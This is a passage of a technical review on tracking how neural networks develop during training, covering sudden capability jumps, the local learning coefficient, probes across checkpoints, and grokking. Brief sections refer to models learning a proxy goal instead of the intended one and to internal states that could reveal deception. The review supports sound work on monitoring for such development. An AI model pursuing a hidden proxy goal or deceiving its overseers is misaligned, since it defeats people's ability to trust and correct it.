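Hong and Hong offer further evidence from one model with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespeare letter by letter. They report that several measures of its vocabulary changed together and argue that this rules out an artefact. But one of those measures counts correctly spelled words, which uses the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer criticised, because a word is correct only if every letter is right. The result therefore adds little evidence.

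Before treating a jump as a transition, researchers should check whether it also appears in a continuous measure and whether it depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. In a long run, a change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens looks abrupt on a linear axis, but much less abrupt on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling of tokens has the same width.

### Sharp changes from gradual parts

The multiplication that makes all-or-nothing scores jump can also happen inside a network. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences containing two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label. A third image matched one of the first two, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model couldn't memorise them. For a long time it guessed between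 the two labels and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose suddenly to almost 100% as induction heads formed.

To find out why, the team held parts of the computation at their correct values from the start of training and watched the network learn the rest. They concluded that the jump probably comes from three parts that have to work together. One copies information forward from the previous token, another finds the matching image, and the last copies its label to the output. When the other two parts were already in place, the network learned the label-copying part along a smooth curve and the matching part along a nearly smooth one.

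A toy model shows how this could produce a sudden change. Suppose the output is a × b × c, the target is 1, and all three numbers start at 0.1. Each update changes a in proportion to b × c, which is only 0.01, so a barely moves, and the same is true of b and c. As each number grows, it makes the updates to the other two larger, and the loss drops quickly after a long plateau. If b and c are 1 from the start, a closes a steady fraction of the remaining gap with each update.

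The parts may not grow steadily across the checkpoints of an ordinary run. In the toy model, a, b and c also grow slowly and then quickly when they are trained together. But the output is only 12.5% of its target when each of them is halfway there, so researchers who measured the parts could see the change coming before it was obvious in behaviour.

The three parts also help to explain when the jump happens. Using more kinds of image delayed the matching part, using more labels delayed the copying part, and either change delayed the jump. Singh and colleagues used a small model and an artificial task, so these parts may not account for the transition in large language models. Kangaslahti and colleagues infer from sudden breakthroughs that a model either knows a concept or doesn't, with little in between. The small-model result still weakens that inference. A claim that a mechanism appeared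 all at once during training needs evidence from the mechanism as well as from behaviour.

### The name "phase transition"

Many researchers call any of these sudden changes a phase transition. Physicists use the term more strictly, for cases where an overall property of a system, such as the density of water, changes abruptly or begins to follow a different law when a condition such as temperature crosses a critical value. They explain this through an energy-like quantity whose lowest point determines the state of the system. In transitions like water turning to steam, this quantity has two low points, and the system switches state when the second becomes lower than the first.

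An S-shaped learning curve is not enough to show a switch between competing low points, because the toy model produces such a curve without one. Hong and Hong cite a review by Bahri and colleagues, who note that neural networks in training are far from the equilibrium that the physical theory assumes. They regard "phase transition" as a metaphor for a qualitative change.

Defenders of the term have two replies. One uses a looser definition from dynamical systems, which the toy model meets: training undergoes a transition when it stays near one configuration for a while and then moves quickly to another. The other is that some networks meet the strict definition. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, whose work Hong and Hong also describe, analysed a two-layer network learning modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. They derived an energy-like quantity with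 one low point for memorising the examples and another for learning the rule, and showed that the two exchange stability. Singular learning theory, the source of the local learning coefficient, offers a way to look for similar exchanges in other networks.

The strict claim makes predictions that the loose one doesn't. A system with two competing low points can show hysteresis, meaning it switches at a different point when the conditions are reversed. Rubin and his coauthors found hysteresis in their network. Researchers would need evidence of that kind to establish a phase transition in a language model, because its loss or behaviour curve could look the same with or without one.

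## The local learning coefficient: reading development from the loss landscape

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. In 2023, Daniel Murfet and other researchers proposed using it for AI alignment, in a programme they called developmental interpretability. Much of the work now takes place at Timaeus, a research organisation set up to pursue it.

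The programme's central claim is that transitions organise learning. Its founders think enough of what is in a network forms during transitions to make them a useful guide to the rest. A model changes slowly between transitions, so people watching it can extrapolate, but extrapolation fails during a transition. If researchers could detect the important transitions, they would know which checkpoints to examine closely, and developers could stop a run when a dangerous capability began to form. The founders admitted that nobody knew how common transitions were in large networks, or whether they were a good target for alignment work.

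The in-context learning score detects a transition only because researchers already had that capability in mind. Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) from a checkpoint and a loss function alone, without guessing which capability to look for.

### Volume and complexity

Suppose a checkpoint's parameters are at a minimum of the loss, so that no small change improves them. Consider all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum, and call the volume they fill V(ε). Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, define the LLC by how quickly this volume shrinks as ε approaches zero:

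V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

Here c is a constant and λ is the LLC. The full formula also contains a power of log(1/ε), which changes much more slowly.

With a single parameter w and a loss of w², the values of w whose loss is within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. When ε shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the first interval shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10. A parameter that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing to the LLC.

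When parameters affect the loss separately, their contributions to the LLC add up, so a network with d parameters that all behave like w² has an LLC of d/2. Most networks have a much lower LLC because their parameters can compensate for one another. In the earlier toy model with output a × b × c and target 1, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. The loss depends only on the product, so the LLC is 1/2 instead of 3/2.

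The LLC depends on how fast the low-loss interval shrinks, not on how steeply the loss curves. A loss of 100w² gives an interval ten times narrower than w² does, but both intervals shrink at the same rate, so the LLC is 1/2 for both. Researchers usually measure curvature with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. At the minimum, the Hessian is zero both for w⁴ and for a parameter with no effect on the loss, so it doesn't distinguish them.

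People read the LLC as a measure of complexity because it reflects how much information is needed to specify the parameters. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, describe it as the number of extra bits needed each time the permitted excess loss is halved. A solution with an LLC 40 higher than another's needs 40 more bits than the other at each halving.

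### The sampling estimator

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues, who introduced the estimator that most of this research uses in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), instead disturb the parameters and see how much the loss rises:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of sampled neighbours − loss of the checkpoint)

The neighbours come from a sampler that starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move towards lower loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint and some random noise. Over time, the sampler visits a parameter setting w with probability proportional to

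exp(−nβ × loss of w − (γ/2) × squared distance of w from the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of data samples, and the inverse temperature β controls how much the loss counts compared with the noise. The localisation strength γ sets how strong the pull is. Raising nβ keeps the sampler at lower losses, and multiplying by nβ at the end corrects for this.

The one-parameter examples show why this works. If we ignore the pull, the average loss of the samples is 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives the correct coefficients, 1/2 and 1/4.

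A harder check uses deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear steps, because their exact learning coefficients are known. The estimator recovers these values, even for parameters found by ordinary training. Exact values are much harder to obtain for nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, derives an upper bound on the LLC rather than its exact value. For transformers, Wang and colleagues therefore don't claim that the size of an estimate is accurate, although they have some confidence that the larger of two estimates corresponds to the larger true LLC.

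### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Watanabe's main result concerns a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting and revises these probabilities as data arrive. His free energy formula gives a score to the neighbourhood of each minimum:

free energy ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

The formula also has smaller terms, including the effect of the learner's initial probabilities. After n samples, almost all the probability is in the neighbourhood with the lowest free energy. Since n grows faster than log n, complexity matters most when data are scarce, but loss outweighs it as the data accumulate.

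Suppose one solution's loss is 0.01 lower than another's and its LLC is 40 higher. Their free energies are equal when 0.01 × n = 40 × log n, at about n = 43,000 samples. At 10,000 samples, the better fit lowers the complex solution's free energy by 100 and the extra complexity raises it by 368, so the simpler solution has nearly all the probability. At 100,000 samples, the figures are 1,000 and 461, so the complex solution has nearly all of it. The change is very sharp because probability depends exponentially on free energy. With 5% fewer samples than the crossover, the simpler solution is over 200 million times as probable, and with 5% more the odds are about the reverse. This is a phase transition in the strict sense, with the amount of data in the role of temperature.

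Many training rationales depend on the claim that training favours simple solutions, and the formula lets us calculate when it does. The result can also count against a rationale. Suppose the simpler solution pursues a proxy, the complex one pursues the intended goal, and they behave differently on only a few training examples. If those examples become ten times rarer, the gap in loss falls to 0.001 and the crossover moves to about 527,000 samples, more than twelve times as many as before.

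All of this describes Bayesian inference. Gradient descent instead moves a single network in small steps, and may never bring it near the solution with the lowest free energy. The formula also leaves out the order in which a network learns things, and Wheaton's argument about deception depends on that order. The link between Bayesian inference and gradient descent is an analogy supported by experiments. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that in small autoencoders (networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it), both kinds of learning jumped between the same sort of solutions, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly when they did.

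### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues looked for such changes in a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the curve, and marked a boundary wherever it levelled off. This divided the run into five stages. They then used other measurements to find out what happened in each.

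| Stage | Training steps | What the other measurements found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which. |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use their positions. |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token begin to form. The LLC falls. |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves. |
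| LM5 | 17,000 to the end | No significant change. |

The first four stages therefore matched structure that researchers already knew how to measure. But the team chose what to measure in each stage after training, and some measurement is likely to change over a long stretch of training. Changes that happen at a boundary are better evidence. Removing the model's information about token positions made almost no difference to its loss until the boundary between LM1 and LM2, when it began to increase the loss. The model's predictions were also closest to simple statistics of token pairs at about that point. None of the boundaries is obvious in the loss curve.

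The later boundaries are less clean. The heads that make up the induction circuit began to work together in LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's output, and the previous-token heads kept strengthening through LM3 and LM4. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that parts that develop gradually can combine to produce a sudden result. Four further runs with different seeds also went through LM1 to LM4, but in some of them the last stage split into two.

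The second model in the study had about 50,000 parameters and a narrower task. Each input gave it several pairs of numbers related by a hidden linear rule, and it had to work out the rule and apply it to a new case. It first learned to guess without using the examples, then learned to use them. In the third and fourth stages its LLC fell, and many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. It kept improving on typical inputs during these stages but got worse on unusually large ones, which developers would have missed if they had tested only typical inputs.

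The comparison with Hessian measures comes from this regression model. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. At some points curvature fell while the LLC rose, and at others the reverse happened. The team reported no such comparison for the whole language model, but Wang and colleagues compared the two measures on its individual attention heads and also found the LLC more informative.

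### Refined coefficients for single attention heads

A single LLC for the whole network can't show where a change took place. Wang and colleagues refined it in two ways. For a weight-refined LLC, the sampler varies one component, such as an attention head, and holds the others fixed. A data-refined LLC uses the loss on a different collection of text, such as computer code, to measure how much of the component's complexity relates to that text.

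They applied both to the 16 attention heads of the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' curves started out alike and then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched what the heads did by the end of training, such as attending to the previous token or completing repeated patterns. In the second layer, heads with low values tended to follow simple rules, and heads with high values had memorised more token sequences. The match is slightly less impressive because one of the categories, "multigram heads", includes every head that didn't fit another type.

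The model's two induction heads had almost the same weight-refined LLC at the end of training, but one scored clearly higher when the LLC was measured on code. The researchers predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. To check this by other means, they disabled each head in turn and looked at which predictions got worse the most. For the head that scored higher on code, these predictions involved more punctuation and special characters.

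The researchers also predicted when a change would appear in training. From about LM3 onwards, the first-layer multigram heads seemed to lose information about simple sequences, although they were still involved in predicting sequences of some kind. The researchers suspected that these heads had begun to pass information to the second layer, where other heads used it for harder patterns. To test this, they cut off what the first-layer heads supplied to a second-layer head that helps close brackets. The second-layer head's predictions for nested brackets got worse, and this effect appeared at the point in training where they expected it. By the end of training, the cut had little effect on its predictions for simple brackets. This is stronger evidence than a curve that levels off at a time that fits the hypothesis, because the result could easily have contradicted the prediction.

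### Reinforcement learning in a gridworld

Many worries about alignment concern models that learn from reward. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to such models in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. They replaced the loss with regret, the difference between the average reward of the best possible policy and that of the current one. In their version of the Bayesian learner, a policy's probability falls exponentially as its regret on the recorded episodes rises. They proved that the free energy formula then holds with regret in place of loss. One condition of the proof is that no episode can earn more than the best policy would from the same starting point, which is true when actions have fixed results and the network can represent the best policy.

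They predicted from the formula that regret in ordinary reinforcement learning would stay level for long periods and then drop suddenly, and that the LLC would rise at each drop.

They tested these on a mouse agent that moves around an 11 × 11 grid to find a piece of cheese and earns more reward for getting there sooner. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. There are only 14,520 possible situations, so they could calculate regret exactly and see what the agent would do in each situation.

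In these runs the agent typically went through three phases:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, whatever the position of the cheese.
2. It headed for the top-left corner and passed through the cheese if that was on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

Across 25 runs with different seeds, the LLC estimate averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Regret goes down in steps while the LLC goes up, a pattern the team calls "opposing staircases."

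The second phase is a small case of the problem in Hubinger's coin example. In the run described in detail, stopping after 2,000 updates would have produced an agent that seeks the corner. When the cheese is always in the corner, the agent never learns anything better, because nothing it experiences distinguishes seeking the cheese from seeking the corner. On the Bayesian account, the agent stays in this phase because seeking the corner is simpler, and the extra reward from seeking the cheese doesn't yet make up for the added complexity.

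The results match both predictions. An agent in the first phase can ignore everything it sees, while one in the third has to compare its own position with that of the cheese, so any reasonable measure of complexity would put the phases in the same order. The rising LLC is therefore good evidence that the estimator works in reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that a trade-off between regret and complexity drives the training. Predicting when each transition should occur would test the trade-off more directly. Elliott and colleagues described the timing of the move from the first phase to the second very accurately, but with an equation they had fitted to finished runs.

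They also chose the settings for the 25 runs because these most often produced two transitions. With other settings the agent sometimes skipped the second phase, and when future rewards counted for more, it could skip that phase every time. In the third phase the LLC gradually fell in every run, although the policy hardly changed. The team attributes this to training producing simpler representations of the same policy. A falling LLC at constant regret would also lower the free energy, but neither prediction covers this case.

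### Susceptibilities and larger models

More recently, Timaeus has studied how training data shape a component. *Structural Inference* (Baker et al., 2025) introduced susceptibilities, which measure how a component's refined LLC would respond to a tiny change in the data mix. If a head's refined LLC responds strongly to slightly more code, the head is probably doing something related to code. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) calculates susceptibilities for individual tokens and uses the five stages from the earlier language model as its timeline.

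George Wang and Murfet reversed the procedure in *Patterning* (2026). They chose a change in a model's structure, then used susceptibilities to work out how to reweight the training data to produce it. In a small language model, this made the induction circuit form earlier or later. On a bracket-balancing task, they could choose which of two algorithms the network learned by targeting the algorithms' LLCs. Their reasoning assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour, so these successful interventions give that assumption some support.

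The models in most of these experiments are tiny. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis of the induction circuit on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, and *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies the approach to models over ten times that size. Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Hoogland and colleagues expect larger models to change more gradually, which could make stages harder to separate. The language model they studied also lacked MLP layers, which make up a large share of an ordinary transformer's parameters.

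### What the estimates depend on

Computing time limits how many checkpoints researchers can examine. For the language model with 3 million parameters, the full set of estimates took about 200 hours on one high-end graphics processor. With fewer sampling chains, each run took the team about two hours on a different kind of chip. They found that computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that held up to a billion parameters, with the same number of checkpoints and samples, the full version would take about 67,000 hours and the version with fewer chains about 670. Reinforcement learning also requires running the environment. Elliott and colleagues used a small simulated world, but at their settings one estimate still requires 144 million episodes.

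The sampler's settings also affect the estimate. If its steps are too large, the estimate can diverge, and if they are too small, it doesn't settle before sampling ends. If the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak, the sampler drifts to a better solution and the estimate no longer describes the checkpoint. Settings that work at the end of training can fail near the beginning. The positions of the stage boundaries depend on further choices, such as the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau. Once researchers have fixed all of these, a program can find the stages without their judgement. Researchers using the LLC to test a training story could therefore choose the settings on a trial run and keep them unchanged afterwards.

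A more basic problem is that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one. The sampler may then find neighbours with lower loss than the checkpoint, which lowers the estimate and could make it negative. A stronger pull toward the checkpoint prevents this, and Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training that way. They find it surprising that the method works at all so far from a minimum, and leave the explanation to future research. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises the pull as ad hoc and the sampling as slow, and proposes a direct estimate of the volume around a network that avoids both.

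Even a perfect estimate would show only that the network's complexity had changed. The cause of the fall in LM3 is still unclear, and *Embryology of a Language Model* lists the main developments in LM5 as undetermined. A flat curve also doesn't rule out a change. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to produce separate stages. A new goal that affects behaviour in a few rare situations might involve too little of the network to register.

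## Probes and progress measures applied at every checkpoint

The LLC is most useful when nobody knows what to look for. But a training story includes a claim about what the model should have acquired, such as a concept or an algorithm, and researchers can look for that directly. They can use a probe if they know only what information the model should contain, or build a progress measure if they know the mechanism in detail. A progress measure is a number computed from the model's internals that tracks how far the mechanism has formed.

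### The probing procedure

Suppose researchers want to know when a language model learns whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They would:

1. Collect sentences that stop just before the verb, and label each one "singular" or "plural".
2. Run the sentences through one checkpoint and record the activations at a chosen layer, at the last word.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from most of these activations.
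4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on sentences they held back.
5. Repeat this with the same sentences at every checkpoint, and usually at every layer.

The classifier computes

probability of "plural" = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w gives each activation a weight, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers keep the classifier this simple because a more powerful one might work out the answer itself from the words.

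A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, using sentences with misleading nouns between the subject and the verb. The probe's accuracy rose to 93% after roughly 1,000 training steps. But always guessing the more common answer gives 67%, and a baseline given only the last word before the verb gets 85%. About two-thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing was therefore available from that one word.

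Researchers also need a rule for deciding from the accuracy curve when a property appeared. Wang and colleagues use the interval in which the curve rises most steeply, with training steps on a logarithmic scale. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes the parameters that turn a model's final activations into scores for each token, uses a threshold. A category counts as present once accuracy is at least 55%, and at least 5 points above its starting value, for three checkpoints in a row. By this rule, 19 of 35 categories appeared at step 256 in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. A low threshold picks up weak early signals, and the steepest rise may come much later on the same curve. A test of which property appears first, such as Wheaton's, therefore needs the same rule for both properties.

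### A new probe at each checkpoint or the same one throughout

Researchers can train a new probe at every checkpoint or train one probe and apply it unchanged to the others. The results can differ because a network may keep a piece of information but change the direction in activation space that carries it.

In a hypothetical example, plural sentences shift the activations one unit along some direction, and singular sentences shift them one unit the other way. The activations also contain random noise with a standard deviation of half a unit. A probe aligned with the direction is right 98% of the time. If training rotates the direction by 60 degrees, the same probe's accuracy drops to 84%, and after 90 degrees it is no better than chance. A new probe trained after either rotation would still score 98%.

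A fixed probe can therefore create a false onset. If researchers train it on the final checkpoint and apply it to earlier ones, the concept seems to appear when its direction reaches its final position, even if the model had the concept all along. If they train it on an early checkpoint and apply it to later ones, the model seems to lose a concept it still has.

Retraining avoids both errors, but accuracy may then rise because a concept has become easier for a linear classifier to read, even though the network already contained it in a more complicated form. Each new probe may also rely on a different feature that correlates with the concept, so a flat accuracy curve can hide a change in how the model represents the concept or in what the probe detects. To test a claim about persistence, researchers can use both a fixed probe and retrained ones. If the fixed probe stays accurate, the same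 direction still carries the information. If only the retrained probes stay accurate, researchers can compare the directions of successive probes to see how far the representation has moved.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared a fixed probe with retrained probes during reinforcement learning on computer code. Their prompts assigned a task to each of several entities, and the probes had to identify one entity's task. The fixed probe, trained on the starting model, fell from 86% accuracy to 71% at later checkpoints, about twice the drop of the retrained probes, which fell to 79%. These figures are tentative because the retrained probe showed no clear trend in another analysis in the same paper, and some of the data and code are not public.

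### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) was an early study that probed many concepts throughout training. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. The study examined whether it still developed concepts that human players use, and when.

They defined each concept as a function that assigns a number to any position. Some functions came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written rules for scoring features such as king safety and piece mobility. The team wrote another 116, including one for whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. They trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer and checkpoint, on up to 100,000 positions from human games. Since the positions and the procedure stayed the same, any change in a probe's accuracy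 had to come from the network.

For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw board instead of the activations, and trained probes to predict random numbers instead of concepts. The first comparison excludes concepts the network doesn't have to learn. For example, a probe can read a player's piece count straight from the board, so it succeeds even on an untrained network.

In a training run of a million steps, many concepts became easier to read starting at about step 32,000. The probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position poorly until about step 16,000. By step 64,000, probes on the network's middle layers could explain more than 75% of the variation in that score. A second training run gave very similar results.

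Evidence from AlphaZero's play points to the same period. The value of each side's pieces began to predict the network's evaluation of a position at about 16,000 steps, and king safety and mobility did so from about 32,000. The network adopted standard openings between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between checkpoints before seeing the other results. He judged that the network had a solid grasp of what pieces are worth at 32,000 steps but not at 16,000. This agreement makes it more likely that the probes tracked something relevant to play, but it doesn't show that any particular direction influenced a move.

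The choice of layer also mattered. In well-trained versions of the network, probes for threats did best at an early layer and much worse at later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network used this information in further calculations and then discarded it, or changed it into a form that a linear probe can't read. Someone who probed only the last layer might have concluded that the network had never learned to represent threats.

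### Language, facts and reasoning in RoBERTa

Claims about the order of learning often compare different kinds of knowledge. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Probing Across Time*, 2021) made such a comparison for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained to fill in blanked-out words. They repeated its training, saved about 62 checkpoints and ran five sets of tests on each.

The model learned grammar quickly. On tests such as labelling parts of speech, 97% of the total improvement came in the first 20% of training. Most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training to reach 97% of their best score, and some of those scores fluctuated or fell. The model learned little of the reasoning it was tested on, and did no better than guessing on tasks such as comparing the sizes of objects. It learned these skills in mostly the same order when the team changed the kind and amount of training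 text. The poor reasoning result applies only to this small model from several years ago, and later models reason far better.

Liu and colleagues call all five sets of tests probes, but they trained classifiers for only one of them, which covers grammar. In the others, the model filled in a blank or scored sentences by how likely they were. They tested grammar both ways and found fast learning both times, so that result doesn't depend on the classifiers. For facts, they tested only whether the model could give the answer. A classifier might have found the same facts in the model's activations earlier.

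### Twelve concepts in Pythia

Wang and colleagues examined this possible delay between information and behaviour in more recent models. They probed two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at 19 checkpoints for 12 concepts, including parts of speech, types of named entity and word frequency.

In the smaller model, the probe for singular and plural verbs improved fastest around step 297, and the model's preference for grammatical sentences around step 1,414. The information was therefore readable well before it had its main effect on behaviour. However, the probe and the behavioural test used different sentences, so part of the delay may come from a difference in difficulty.

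Ravulapalli and Chadha found no such delay in another task. They tested a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters on prompts that assign tasks to entities, and specified in advance how they would compare when the probe and the model's answers began to improve. They detected no difference in timing, although the probe ended up far more accurate than the answers, at 97% against 61%. The probe was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint, so it may have begun to improve before then. An alignment argument therefore can't assume that internal signs of a capability will appear before the capability shows in the model's answers.

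Wang and colleagues also looked for a still earlier sign, in how strongly the training loss depends on a concept. At each checkpoint, they calculated how the loss would change if the activations moved slightly in each direction. They then compared the sensitivity along the probe's directions with the amount expected by chance:

engagement = log₂(share of the sensitivity in the concept's directions ÷ share expected by chance)

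If the concept occupies 10 of 1,000 dimensions, its expected share is 1%. An actual share of 4% is two doublings above that, so the engagement is 2. Concept Energy is this engagement minus the engagement of a control probe trained on random labels.

The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in probe accuracy for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. The loss therefore seems to become sensitive to a concept before a probe can read it well. But the result depends heavily on which Concept Energy event is used. When the team used the highest peak instead of the first one, the counts fell to 8 and 7. When they used the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, only 4 concepts in each model showed the predicted order.

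### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

The main objection to probing is that a model need not use the information a probe can extract. The probe itself might compute the concept, or it might detect something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, chess positions in which a queen is under attack usually share other features, and a probe might detect those instead.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to deal with the first possibility. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. Researchers subtract the probe's accuracy on this task from its accuracy on the real one, and call the difference selectivity. A probe that scores 93% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels has a selectivity of 23 points, which is better evidence than a score of 95% from a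 probe that also gets 92% on random labels. Wang and colleagues use selectivity as their main measure of whether a concept is readable.

A control task shows that a probe's success isn't just memorisation, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 by removing the direction a probe had found and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. Others add to the activations along the direction, which is called steering.

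Ravulapalli and Chadha steered several Pythia checkpoints on prompts that the model had answered wrongly. They pushed the activations away from the model's answer and towards either the correct answer or the answer the probe had read. As a control, they also pushed the activations equally far in a random direction. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each push corrected in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

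| Training step | Push towards the correct answer | Push towards the probe's answer | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

By step 8,000, the model's later layers responded to the right push, so the direction could affect the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha can't tell how much of the later improvement came from better probe readings and how much from a more responsive network. They also point out that successful steering doesn't show that the undisturbed model uses the direction. A large push may produce activations that never occur in normal use.

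A correct probe paired with a wrong answer could mean that the model's internal state contains information its output lacks, which would matter for arguments about deception. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this at the final checkpoint by training one classifier on the internal state and another on the scores the model gave to each possible answer. Among 193 wrong answers, the first classifier identified the correct task 14% of the time and the second 18%. The internal state therefore had no detectable advantage over the output scores, although with so little training data the comparison could have missed one.

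A convincing test of a claim such as Wheaton's would combine these methods. Researchers would probe for the concept of the intended goal, compare the probe with a control task, and remove or shift the direction it finds to see whether the model's choices change. They would repeat the intervention at each checkpoint, because a direction that has no effect early in training may have one later. They would also need suitable labels. If they label texts by whether each describes an assistant following instructions, the probe may detect only the topic.

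### Progress measures in grokking

When researchers understand the whole mechanism, they can measure how well it works at each checkpoint instead of looking for one piece of information. The most complete example comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but learns to handle new cases only much later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Nanda and colleagues explained how this happens in a small transformer.

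The transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which means that totals wrap around to 0 at 113. It trained on only some of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did very badly on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's algorithm. For a few whole numbers k, called key frequencies, it represents the inputs a and b as angles on a circle, 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them through identities such as

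cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

This gives the angle for a + b, and going round the circle takes care of the wrap-around. The network then scores each possible answer c by adding up, over the key frequencies,

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every term equals 1 when c is correct. With a single frequency, some wrong answer would always score about 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The wrong answers that score close to 1 are different for each frequency, so adding several terms separates the correct answer from the others.

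The team derived two progress measures from this algorithm. To calculate restricted loss, they keep only the part of the network's output that uses the key frequencies. A low value means the trigonometric algorithm works well by itself. To calculate excluded loss, they remove that part and use only the training pairs. A low value means the network has memorised those pairs and can answer them without the algorithm.

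These measures divide the run into three phases, which the ordinary training and test losses can't distinguish.

| Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | Low | Falls sharply | Falls further | High |

During circuit formation, the network gradually moves from memorised answers to the algorithm, but its performance on new pairs hardly changes because the memorised part still interferes. Weight decay, which pushes parameters to be smaller during training, favours the algorithm because it can produce the same answers with smaller parameters. Test accuracy jumps in the cleanup phase, when the network loses the memorising components. Later experiments that altered the conditions for grokking support this account of two competing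 mechanisms.

The claim that the network learned the general rule suddenly would therefore be wrong, even though test accuracy supports it. The measures offer stronger evidence than a probe because they test a complete algorithm through its effect on the output. However, the team could define them only after learning which frequencies the finished network used. If another run used different frequencies, restricted loss calculated with the old ones could stay high while the same kind of algorithm formed.

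Course notes from the Bau Lab, a research group that studies the internals of neural networks, state that the team could predict grokking before it appeared in test accuracy. But the measures, as Barez and colleagues describe them, depend on the outcome, so this is a prediction in hindsight. A real forecast would need a measure that doesn't, such as how strongly the output is concentrated in any small set of frequencies. Researchers could develop the measure on one run and apply it unchanged to the next.

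### Recall circuits and the problem of false alarms

Grokking experiments train a network repeatedly on a small dataset, so the same phases may not occur when a language model is pretrained on huge amounts of text. But Barez and colleagues cite a similar result from factual learning. Zucchet and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model's factual knowledge stopped improving for a while, then improved rapidly. They found that attention-based circuits for recalling facts formed during the plateau. Someone who tracked only the scores could have wrongly concluded that the model had stopped learning.

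Barez and colleagues think such circuits could give early warning of a capability, but they note that nearly all the evidence is retrospective. Researchers first identify a structure that matters in a trained model, then look for it in earlier checkpoints. Because this procedure selects structures that did lead to a capability, it can't show how often similar structures form and lead to nothing. Developers would need to know that before stopping an expensive run because such a structure had appeared.

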